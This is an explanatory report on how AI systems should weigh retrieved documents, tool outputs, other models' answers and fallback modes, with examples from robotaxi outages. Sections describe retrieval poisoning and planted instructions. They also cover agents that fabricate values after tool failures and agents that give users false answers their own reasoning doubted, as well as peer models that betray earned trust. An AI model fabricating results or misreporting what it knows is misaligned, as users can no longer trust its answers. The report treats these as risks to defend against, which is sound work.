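The models' scores without documents are less impressive than they look, because the right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases. A program that always answered "no" would come close to GPT-4o's score. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that the wrong documents might have done less harm if the prompts hadn't told the models to answer from them.

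Confidence can help reveal a conflict in some models but not others. Meditron3-8B became less certain when it received a wrong document, while Llama-3.1-8B usually stayed almost fully certain. When the models were asked whether mobile phones cause cancer and given a wrong document, Meditron kept the right answer with a probability of 59%, while Llama switched to the wrong one with a probability of 87%.

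### When only some of the passages are false

A search usually returns a mixture of accurate and false passages. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 100 questions about common misconceptions and supplied three passages with each. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones. GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly without any passages. It then got 28 of those 74 wrong with three clean passages, 31 with one false passage among the three, 34 with two, and 42 when all three were false. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 42%, 48%, 58% and 56% of the questions it had originally answered correctly wrong in the same four conditions, respectively.

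The first figure is surprising, since clean passages should not make a model abandon a right answer. But Yigit-Sert chose the passages by automatic search, and some may not have contained the answer. The study also marked an answer wrong if it omitted the correct fact, even when it stated nothing false.

The confidence scores suggest that many of these errors were of this kind. Yigit-Sert graded the wording of each answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. With three false passages, GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average than its wrong answers with clean passages. Since no answer can score above 2, the wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most 0.4, so most of them were hedged. The false passages caused 14 more errors than the clean ones and made the errors more assertive, so a user is less likely to question them. Even a single false passage raised the average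 score of wrong answers by 1.2 points. The grades are one researcher's judgement of a small set of answers, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from grading alone.

### Irrelevant and plausible documents

A document about the wrong subject can do less harm than one that seems to fit. *MUDDLE* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the damage depended on how the unwanted text related to the question, and some off-topic documents improved the answers. It is plausible that off-topic documents do less harm, because a model can more easily recognise that a page about medieval poetry doesn't answer a question about a film director.

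Do and colleagues report a similar effect for questions with a false premise, such as one about an event that never took place. They looked at cases in which a model had identified the false premise without documents. They argue that failed searches helped here because the documents were so obviously unhelpful that the models relied on what they had learned in training. However, only four of the eight models did better after a failed search than after a successful one, and three did worse. The largest improvement, GPT-4.1's rise from 0% to 100%, is based on about two questions.

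Irrelevant text can also do harm. After a failed search, models lost between 10% and 32% of their right answers on ordinary questions they could answer alone. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded what they had learned in over 60% of cases when context was present, whether or not it was relevant. A designer should therefore drop weak matches rather than always fill all five places.

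### Asking the model to check

Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that telling a model to check a document first, as a safeguard, can make matters worse. They wrote a true and a false passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events and tested them with different prompts. The ordinary prompt let the model use both sources and settle conflicts by its own judgement. The "Verify" prompt told it to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from the passage or decline.

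For events that the models could have learned about in training, the Verify prompt raised o4-mini's rate of adopting false answers from 34% to 87%, and GPT-5.1's from 43% to 75%. It also made the models decline to answer some questions when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 63%, below the 78% it reached with no passage, so under this prompt even a source that was always right would make it less accurate than having no source.

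The harm came mainly from telling the model to answer from the passage. In a comparison on 902 newer questions, models adopted false answers more often when the prompt gave the passage priority without a check, and adding the check reduced this in all five models. Another prompt included a warning that the passage might be misleading and an instruction to prioritize the model's own knowledge. On the older events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers that the Verify prompt had displaced, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point.

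A model has almost nothing to check a passage against when the passage describes events after its training ended. The models answered only 1% to 10% of such questions correctly on their own, and with the ordinary prompt they adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers. The Verify prompt lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption of false answers by 11 points, but it also lowered accuracy on true passages by 16 points. If one passage in ten is false, the model loses about 14 right answers per hundred questions to avoid about one false answer. The Verify prompt is therefore worth using only if a false answer is more than 13 times as bad as a missing one.

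### Planted documents

An attacker needs little access to exploit a model's reliance on retrieved documents. Researchers who study retrieval poisoning typically assume that the attacker can add text to the collection, for example by publishing a web page, but can't alter the search software or the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) considers an attacker who can add only one document. It suggests that newer models may resist a passage that only asserts a false answer, because they check it against what they learned, but it describes an attack meant to overcome that resistance.

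The share of false documents in the collection hardly matters, because the model reads only what the search selects. One false page among a million makes up a fifth of the evidence if it is one of five pages selected. Yigit-Sert's results show no share of false passages low enough to have no effect, though GPT-4o lost only three more correct answers when one passage in three was false than when all were clean.

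An attacker can also hide instructions in a planted document to make the model take some action. This is a separate attack, and defending against it requires limits on what the model may do.

Designers can keep some false documents out by searching only sources they have approved. But this lowers accuracy when the filter removes a document needed to answer a question. If the filter removed such a document for 10% of questions, and GPT-5 then did as badly as it did after failed searches in Do and colleagues' study, overall accuracy would fall by nearly three percentage points. Filtering also doesn't help when an approved site is compromised.

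Another defence is to have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers. A false document then can't affect how the model reads the others, and the system can require several documents to agree. Suppose the search returns five documents. Each genuine one gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives none, independently of the rest, while every planted one gives the same false answer. (These figures are illustrative.)

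| Documents that must agree | Planted documents it can withstand | Questions answered correctly with none planted | Questions answered correctly with that many planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 2 | 68% | 22% |

The system declines to answer the remaining questions. A system protected against two planted documents therefore loses almost a third of its answers when nobody is attacking, and an attacker who plants two documents can still stop it from answering most questions. The method also can't answer a question that requires combining facts from two documents, and it runs the model five times instead of once. When the system counts agreement, it should count independent publishers rather than pages.

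When a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the system can decline to answer if the documents contradict each other or the model's own answer. However, anyone who can plant a contradiction can then block answers, so the system should at least show the user the conflicting statements and their sources.

### Tools that return wrong results or none

Many models now act as *agents*, which call tools such as web search or a program that runs code and use the results. The same conflict arises when a tool the model has called returns false text. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results of three tools and tested 14 models. On average, the agents adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. Some agents questioned a result in their written reasoning, or even stated the right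 answer there, but still gave the user the false one, usually without a warning.

Repeating a request to a tool helps only if the error doesn't recur. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents 118 data-analysis tasks and found that false data lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. Ordinary retries helped when the data was false once, but when it was false every time, agents checked it and still adopted the wrong answer. Because a second request to the same tool doesn't provide independent evidence, an important result needs a check by another method, such as recalculating a total from the original table.

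Persistent errors can remove the whole benefit of a tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received misleading tool results with otherwise identical agents that received no results. Agents that benefited from accurate tools could do worse with misleading results than with no results.

A tool that fails should report the failure explicitly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure, and agents that received a clear error reported it. This is easy to fix, because a programmer can replace an empty result with an error message without changing the model.

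### A rule for each kind of question

The experiments show that no single instruction suits every question. A prompt that makes a model follow a customer's file will also make it follow a false web page about a well-known fact. A designer can instead sort questions by whether the model could have learned the answer in training.

| Kind of question | Source that should decide | What to check | If no good document arrives |
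|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing fact, such as today's timetable | The document | Its date and publisher, and a second independent source if an error would be costly | Decline, or give the old answer with a warning |
| Stable, well-known fact | Trained knowledge | Whether reliable documents disagree | Answer from training |
| Stable but obscure fact | The document | Whether independent publishers agree | Decline, or say that the answer is uncertain |
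| Private record, such as a booking | The record | That it belongs to the right person and is the current version | Decline |

A model can give an outdated answer about a fast-changing fact even when it has learned the latest one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), four models sometimes preferred an outdated fact even though the researchers could get the newer one from them. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of those cases. The researchers' detector for such conflicts did little better than chance, so a system can't rely on detecting when its model is using an outdated fact. It should put today's date in the prompt and the publication date beside each document.

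For stable facts, the prompt should warn that documents may be wrong and tell the model to give priority to what it learned in training. Designers should test the prompt on the model they use, since telling the model to rely on its own knowledge worked much better with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek V3. The rule also has to allow for scientific corrections. If several reliable publishers contradict the model, the system should report the disagreement instead of just repeating the old answer.

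For private records, the instruction to use only the document is appropriate, because the model can't learn from training which seat a passenger booked. The instruction also removes the model's resistance to false records, so the database needs access controls and a log of changes to protect against them. If the record doesn't list a seat, the model should say so rather than guess.

Some questions need more than one rule. When a passenger asks whether she can get a refund, the answer depends on her booking, today's refund policy and perhaps some arithmetic. The system should retrieve the booking from the airline's database and the policy from the airline's dated policy page, and leave only the arithmetic to the model or a calculator. If the booking or the policy is missing, the system should say which and not promise a refund.

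## Deciding when a model should accept another model's answer

An airline's chatbot may get a refund decision from another model instead of from a policy page. Developers connect models in several ways, and in each, one model's output becomes another model's cue. In *delegation*, one model hands part of a task to another and uses the result. In *review*, a second model checks the first one's work. In *debate*, several models answer, read each other's answers and answer again. In a *panel of judges*, several models vote on an answer or grade it.

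### What agreement is worth

Suppose five models vote on whether a ticket is refundable, and each is right 80% of the time. (The voting figures here are illustrative.) If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If five models share every error, their votes provide no more evidence than one vote, just as two fire apps that display the same satellite's hotspot provide only one detection. Most real panels fall between fully shared and fully independent errors, and some may include a hostile model.

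| Panel of five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Errors independent | 94% |
| One question in ten misleads all five, other errors independent | 89% |
| All five share every error | 80% |
| One member always votes wrong | 82% |
| Two members always vote wrong | 51% |

In the second row, adding more models of the same kind cannot raise the result above 90%, because the whole panel fails on one question in ten. In the last row, the panel is right only when all three honest models are right, which happens about 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 80% for a single honest model.

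Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because models that are both wrong may choose different ones. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, make errors independently, and pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If the same two models are both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the figure falls to 91%.

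### How alike models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

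Using models from different companies helped only a little. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, their answers matched about two percentage points more often if the models came from the same company. A rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy increased the match rate by more than five points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. These models are now old, but if better models still make more similar mistakes, a panel of today's best models from several companies may be less diverse than expected.

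Other studies also find shared errors, though their figures may overstate the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong answer, so the answer key may occasionally have been wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which exaggerates the similarity. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors because they were forecasting the same events.

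Shared errors also weaken review. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects their right answers to questions it gets wrong. A developer who uses a model as a reviewer therefore needs some questions with known answers to find out which errors it misses.

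### Following the majority

Models that see each other's answers can also copy errors they would not have made alone. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked volunteers to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same, obviously wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors in about 32% of trials.

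The new study tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks: a text version of the line test, knowledge questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked those questions again in a fresh conversation that showed seven scripted participants all giving the same wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to that answer. It is close to a misled rate but excludes switches to other wrong answers.

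The average conformity rate was 13.3%. For the six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone, it was 10.4%, about a third of Asch's figure. Each model tended to conform more on tasks that were harder for the other models. Models therefore rely more on their peers when they are less able to answer a question themselves. This is sensible if the peers are more accurate, but it makes false answers most effective on hard questions.

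Soffer and colleagues also labelled the participants as members of the model's own group or another group. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The table gives averages over the three kinds of label.

| Participants the model saw | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Seven wrong, no labels | 13.3% |
| Seven wrong, own group | 16.7% |
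| Six wrong from own group, one right from the other | 21.4% |
| Seven wrong, other group | 7.6% |
| Six wrong from the other group, one right from own | 5.2% |

In Asch's experiments, one dissenter who gave the right answer cut conformity to about 5.5%. Among the models, a dissenter from the other group made a wrong majority from the model's own group more persuasive. Conformity also rose, to 19.6%, when a sentence in the prompt described the wrong participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited, without giving evidence or mentioning the model's own status.

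The models' resistance to outsiders probably did not reflect good judgement, because colour labels reduced conformity most, to 4.2%, even though colour is unrelated to accuracy. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, average conformity without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the effects of group labels disappeared. But the study tested only wrong majorities, so a model that ignored all other answers would have achieved the best possible score, 0%.

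### Misleading and correcting

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both kinds of error. They gave four open models 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again with its first answer still in the conversation.

| Model | Right answers abandoned when all six peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all six were right |
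|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18% | 5% |
| All four | 63% | 52% |

The paper's main comparison makes the gap look larger than the table does. Compared with a mixed group of peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers abandoned by 47 percentage points, while unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers corrected by only 19. But in the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most votes, so a unanimous correct group had less to add. Qwen copied its peers whether they were right or wrong. The questions a model gets wrong are also harder on average, which may make it less likely to accept a correction.

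Even so, three of the four models were easier to mislead than to correct, and this affects how good their peers have to be. Suppose a model is right a share *a* of the time alone, wrong peers overturn a share *m* of its right answers, and correct peers fix a share *f* of its wrong ones. If correct peers never do harm and wrong peers never help, the break-even formula becomes

*p*\* = *am* / (*am* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

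For a model that is right 70% of the time, the averages in the table give a *p*\* of 74%. If *m* and *f* were equal, *p*\* would equal *a*, and the model would gain whenever its peers were right more often than it was. Because the model is easier to mislead than to correct, its peers have to be somewhat more accurate than that. The calculation assumes that the peers' errors are unrelated to the model's own.

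Titles such as "team leader" made models more likely to choose the titled peers' answer, whether or not it was right. In a mixed group, when one peer had a title, models abandoned 21% of their right answers instead of 16%, and corrected slightly fewer of their wrong ones. Qu and colleagues are less optimistic about reasoning than Soffer and colleagues. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the harm from peers who all agreed on a wrong answer, but did not reliably preserve useful corrections. Asking models to reflect before revising made them less likely to change any answer. All four models were small by current standards, and their peers gave no reasons for their answers.

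### Learning whom to trust

A model's track record should be a better guide to its reliability than its title. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala et al., 2025) introduces KAIROS, a test in which a model sees the earlier rounds of a quiz and then its peers' answers to a new question. KAIROS defines a trusted peer as one that has often agreed with the model, even if both were wrong, so an attacker could earn this kind of trust by agreeing with whatever the model says.

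Trusting peers because they had agreed with it before did Qwen2.5-14B more harm than good. When peers gave a plausible wrong answer, the model abandoned 32.5% of its right answers if those peers had always disagreed with it before, and 46% if they had always agreed. When peers gave the correct answer, a history of agreement had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 67% to 72.5%.

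Training made the models more accurate overall. After the best kind of training, which rewarded only right answers, they averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. The test was designed so that peers were right only about a third of the time, so the drop doesn't show that peers are useless. The paper's summary says that training made models less robust to social influence, but its results section says the best version's robustness was comparable to that of untrained models.

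*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that tries to base trust on accuracy. The model first sees only its peers' answers to five earlier questions and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. It then gets the new question, the peers' new answers and its own summary, but not the earlier rounds. Separating these steps stops a persuasive new answer from influencing the model's assessment of its peers.

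In the hostile version of the test, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave answers with deliberate errors. The researchers also tested betrayal, in which the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer and a previously unreliable one gave the right answer. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge and reasoning questions when the model saw the peers' answers without their reasoning.

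| Model | Alone | With peers, no track record | Trusted peer stays honest | Trusted peer betrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 84% | 97% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 83% | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 84% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 70% | 70% | 86% | 62% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score when the trusted peer stayed honest and the lowest when the peer betrayed it. It breaks even when the peer is reliable about 78% of the time, so a few random lapses would do little harm, but an attacker would save the betrayal for a question that mattered. GPT-5-mini gained less from an honest peer but lost little when betrayed, probably because it did more of its own checking. The test covers only a sudden betrayal on one question, so it doesn't show how quickly a model would stop trusting the peer or whether it would notice occasional lies.

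The history also didn't indicate which earlier answers were right, so the model had to judge them from its own knowledge. Qwen 3-4B picked out the reliable peer 97% of the time on the general questions but only about half the time on hard science questions, where it most needed help. A developer can avoid this problem by scoring peers on questions with known answers and giving the model the scores.

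Training with a reliable peer can also weaken a model's ability to solve problems on its own. In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems alongside two peer models, one of which was always right. It scored 73% with those peers but only 5% when both were wrong. The same model scored 65% when trained without peers.

### Choosing an arrangement

Soffer and colleagues recommend that each model commit to an answer before it sees any others, and that the system combine these first answers before any discussion. This prevents copying, but every model has to do the whole task, so a panel of five costs about five times as much to run as one model. It also can't remove errors that the models share from training. The system has to record the first answers and count those instead of any later ones, because Qu and colleagues' models also committed first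 and still gave up 63% of their right answers when all their peers were wrong.

Asking peers for their evidence as well as their answers can help a model a great deal. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen 3-4B on 40 hard science questions, training it separately for each condition. It scored 55% alone, 42.5% when it saw only the answers of one strong and three weak peers, and 82.5% when it also saw their reasoning. But reasoning takes longer to produce and read, and it can mislead. When three of the four peers were deliberately deceptive, seeing their reasoning lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 87.5% to 75%, a difference of five questions. The most useful evidence is something the receiver can check without trusting the peer, such as a calculation it can repeat or a booking record it can open.

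Models of different origin are worth using together if tests show that they fail on different questions. The developer then has to maintain several models and may have to include a weaker one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest choosing the models by comparing their errors on the task itself, since coming from different companies does not reliably mean that they make different errors.

One way to check fewer answers is to ask two models and check only when they disagree. For the next table, we assume a yes-or-no question, a first model that is right 80% of the time, and a check that always finds the correct answer.

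| Second model | Questions that need a check | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, errors independent | 32% | 96% |
| Right 80% of the time, both wrong on 12% of questions | 16% | 88% |
| Hostile, always gives the wrong answer | 80% | 80% |

When the two models share errors, the system runs half as many checks and looks more efficient and reliable, but it misses three times as many mistakes. A hostile second model forces a check on four questions in five and leaves accuracy no higher than the first model's alone. To catch shared errors, the system should also check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. It should use a different method for these checks, such as running the code or looking up the original record, because a third model with the same training may repeat the error.

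### When the other model is better

If one model is clearly stronger than the others, a majority vote can be less accurate than that model alone. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 70% of the time, all with independent errors. The majority is right only 87% of the time. The same reasoning supports delegating to a specialist. A small chatbot that overrules a better fare-calculation model whenever they disagree will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

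The developer has to establish that the other model is stronger by testing both models on questions with known answers, of the kind they will face in use. A title in the prompt doesn't show that a model is stronger, and the weaker model's opinion is poor evidence because weaker judges underrate stronger models. The developer also has to repeat the test when a supplier changes its model.

A model that is usually more accurate can still be compromised, so how far to defer to it should also depend on what its answer can trigger. An airline's chatbot could quote a fare from a specialist model without checking it, provided that the passenger can still cancel. Before the chatbot pays out a large refund, ordinary software should check the amount against the booking and the fare rules, however good the specialist's record is.

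## Falling back on local capability when a source is lost or distrusted

If an airline's chatbot loses contact with the model that calculates fares, it can ask the passenger to try again later, but a car that loses track of its position in moving traffic has to respond within seconds, using whatever still works. Its designers have to choose that response in advance, along with the conditions for entering and leaving fallback.

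### Continue, slow down, stop or ask

A system that has lost a source, or no longer trusts it, has four options.

| Response | When it is safe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue alone | Local capability is good enough for the rest of the task | An airliner cruising on an inertial system that doesn't use GPS |
| Continue with limits | Local capability is good enough at lower speed or for a simpler task | A ferry that can stop within the range of its own sensor |
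| Stop | The system can reach a place where it is in nobody's way, and can stay there | A car parked at the kerb |
| Ask for help | Help comes before the situation gets worse, and the system has a safe default if it doesn't | A chatbot that passes a refund request to a clerk |

How safe it is for a system to stop depends on where it stops. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't finish its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as this condition. In his view, a car that waits for remote help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than its makers claim.

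On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis halted in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, and police blamed a "system failure" (Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost their link to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. The article also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. This explanation for the halt is unofficial, and Baidu had still not published the cause after it resumed part of the service in August (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). If the explanation is right, the problem was the safety rule itself, which the cars followed correctly. ifeng also describes a draft Chinese national standard that would require a self-driving system to handle a lost link or failed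 remote help with its own on-board capability.

Battery charge also limits how long a vehicle can wait. In July 2026, Waymo robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

### How long local capability lasts

Local capability often gets worse with time. An inertial system measures acceleration, adds it up to get speed, and adds up the speed to get distance. If the accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, of *b*, the speed error after time *t* is *bt* and the position error is

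½*bt*²

An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Tilting the sensor by 0.06 degrees has the same effect, because a small part of gravity then registers as movement.

Designers can rearrange the formula to find how long the system can continue before its error reaches a limit *e*. The answer is √(2*e*/*b*).

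| Largest tolerable error | Bias of 0.01 m/s² | Bias of 0.001 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, to stay in a lane | 10 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 50 m, to identify the right street | 100 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 m, to cross open water | 7 minutes | 24 minutes |

A sensor with a tenth of the bias stays accurate enough for only about three times as long. Ten seconds may be enough for a car to pull over, but a car that has to continue needs something to correct the drift.

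*Map matching* compares the car's movements or surroundings with a stored map. If the car turns left and the map shows only one left turn nearby, the car must be at that junction. On a straight road, the map corrects only sideways errors, and the error along the road keeps growing until the next bend. The correction should include speed as well as position. After a minute, the speed in the example is off by 0.6 metres a second. If the computer resets only the position, the next minute adds 54 metres of error, compared with 18 if it also corrects the speed.

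Map matching needs an up-to-date map, roads that differ in shape, and a position estimate that is already roughly right. If two parallel streets are 100 metres apart, a car whose error exceeds 50 metres may match itself to the wrong one. In the example, this can happen after 100 seconds, and the wrong position will then appear to agree with the map.

A camera can limit drift by following fixed objects from one frame to the next. The error then grows mainly with distance travelled, so a car's position estimate stops drifting while it waits at a junction. Recognising a landmark at a known position removes the accumulated error. But the camera needs light, visible detail and objects that stay still, and recognising a landmark also requires a stored record of it. Fog could hide the dock from a ferry, and a power cut could darken the street that a car is trying to recognise.

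On-board autonomy lets a drone keep flying when jamming cuts its radio link. The drone then relies on its own recognition of its surroundings instead of the link. If that recognition is wrong, the operator may no longer be able to correct it.

### Entering and leaving fallback

An intermittent source could make a system switch in and out of fallback every few seconds. A ferry that slowed down and sped up with each switch would be hard for other boats to predict. Engineers avoid this by making fallback quick to enter and slow to leave, a principle called *hysteresis*.

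At one reading a second, the ferry's gate rejects about 36 valid distances an hour, too many for each one to trigger fallback. If the rule requires three rejections among the last five readings, valid distances trigger fallback only about once every two days, assuming their errors are independent. The rule still reacts to a sustained error of 50 metres within three or four seconds. A separate rule should cover missing readings, for example by entering fallback after two seconds without a usable distance.

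To leave fallback, the ferry could require 60 accepted readings in a row. An honest station would take 83 seconds on average to reach 60, because an occasional rejection restarts the count. Requiring 600 in a row would raise that average to more than 11 hours. A longer trial therefore has to allow some failures, for example by requiring 570 of the last 600 readings to pass.

During the trial, the ferry should compare the station's readings with an estimate that the station doesn't correct. If that estimate has drifted too far to be a useful test, the ferry should fix its position from a landmark before making the comparison, and keep to its speed limit until it has done so, because the first readings after an outage are the easiest to fake.

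An attacker can also exploit the switching rule by alternating a minute of good readings with a few false ones. With a fixed one-minute trial, this can cause more than 50 switches back to normal operation in an hour. Doubling the trial after each relapse, to 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, reduces this to five. But a few seconds of false signals can then keep the ferry in fallback for half an hour, so the operator must be able to run the service that way. After several relapses, a person should decide whether to use the station again.

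### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis had a local rule for dark traffic lights, but they still blocked streets because the rule sometimes led them to ask for remote help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker can advise the car but doesn't control it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

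Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo initially refused to disclose how many cars had stalled. Waymo (2026) then gave figures and a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. Traffic lights began failing at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

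Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The second figure counts stops rather than cars, although the county transportation authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it doesn't show how often the cars failed to handle a traffic light without power.

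More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 stops, though some of these cars had parked out of the way. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. City officials told the hearing that people had moved more than 60 cars by hand (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). These figures may all come from Waymo's percentage, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

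*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually texted Waymo's co-chief executive the locations of stuck cars (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026)).

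The problems started before the 5 pm surge. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. The problems also continued after Waymo suspended the service, and the most reports came between 6 and 8 pm. SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

### Why the requests piled up

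A shortage of remote staff can quickly stop a fleet. As an invented example, suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute but cars send 60. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog.

The Voice of San Francisco reports from the hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet across several cities at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per assistant. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times and for different reasons, but during the blackout many cars had the same problem at once.

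The blackout also affected several things that Waymo's fallback relied on. In its filing, Waymo said that power cuts at its own facilities had led it to start calling cars back at about 3 pm. A spokesperson also said that the effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*). Waymo's later accounts mention only the number of requests. The difference matters because extra staff would shorten a queue but couldn't help a car that had no signal.

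Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately could waste time on a car that is still blocked by another.

Critics disagreed about the remedy. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that the government should require backup remote operations. By contrast, William Riggs, an engineering professor, argued in the report carried by Mass Transit that the jams could have cleared if the cars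 had been free to act without the extra check.

The 7,000 crossings give Riggs some support, but Waymo hasn't disclosed how many of them followed a remote confirmation. The cars that requested confirmation may also have been at the more difficult junctions. Without those details, the crossings can't show how safe the cars would have been on their own.

Designers could keep the check but limit how long a car waits for it. If no answer came within 30 seconds, for example, the car could cross if its own sensors had a clear view and otherwise pull over. A delay in the queue would then hold up each car for at most 30 seconds, although a car with no clear view and nowhere to pull over would still be stuck.

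### What changed after the blackout

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. After the blackout, it added an alert for staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there don't need to request confirmation for each light.

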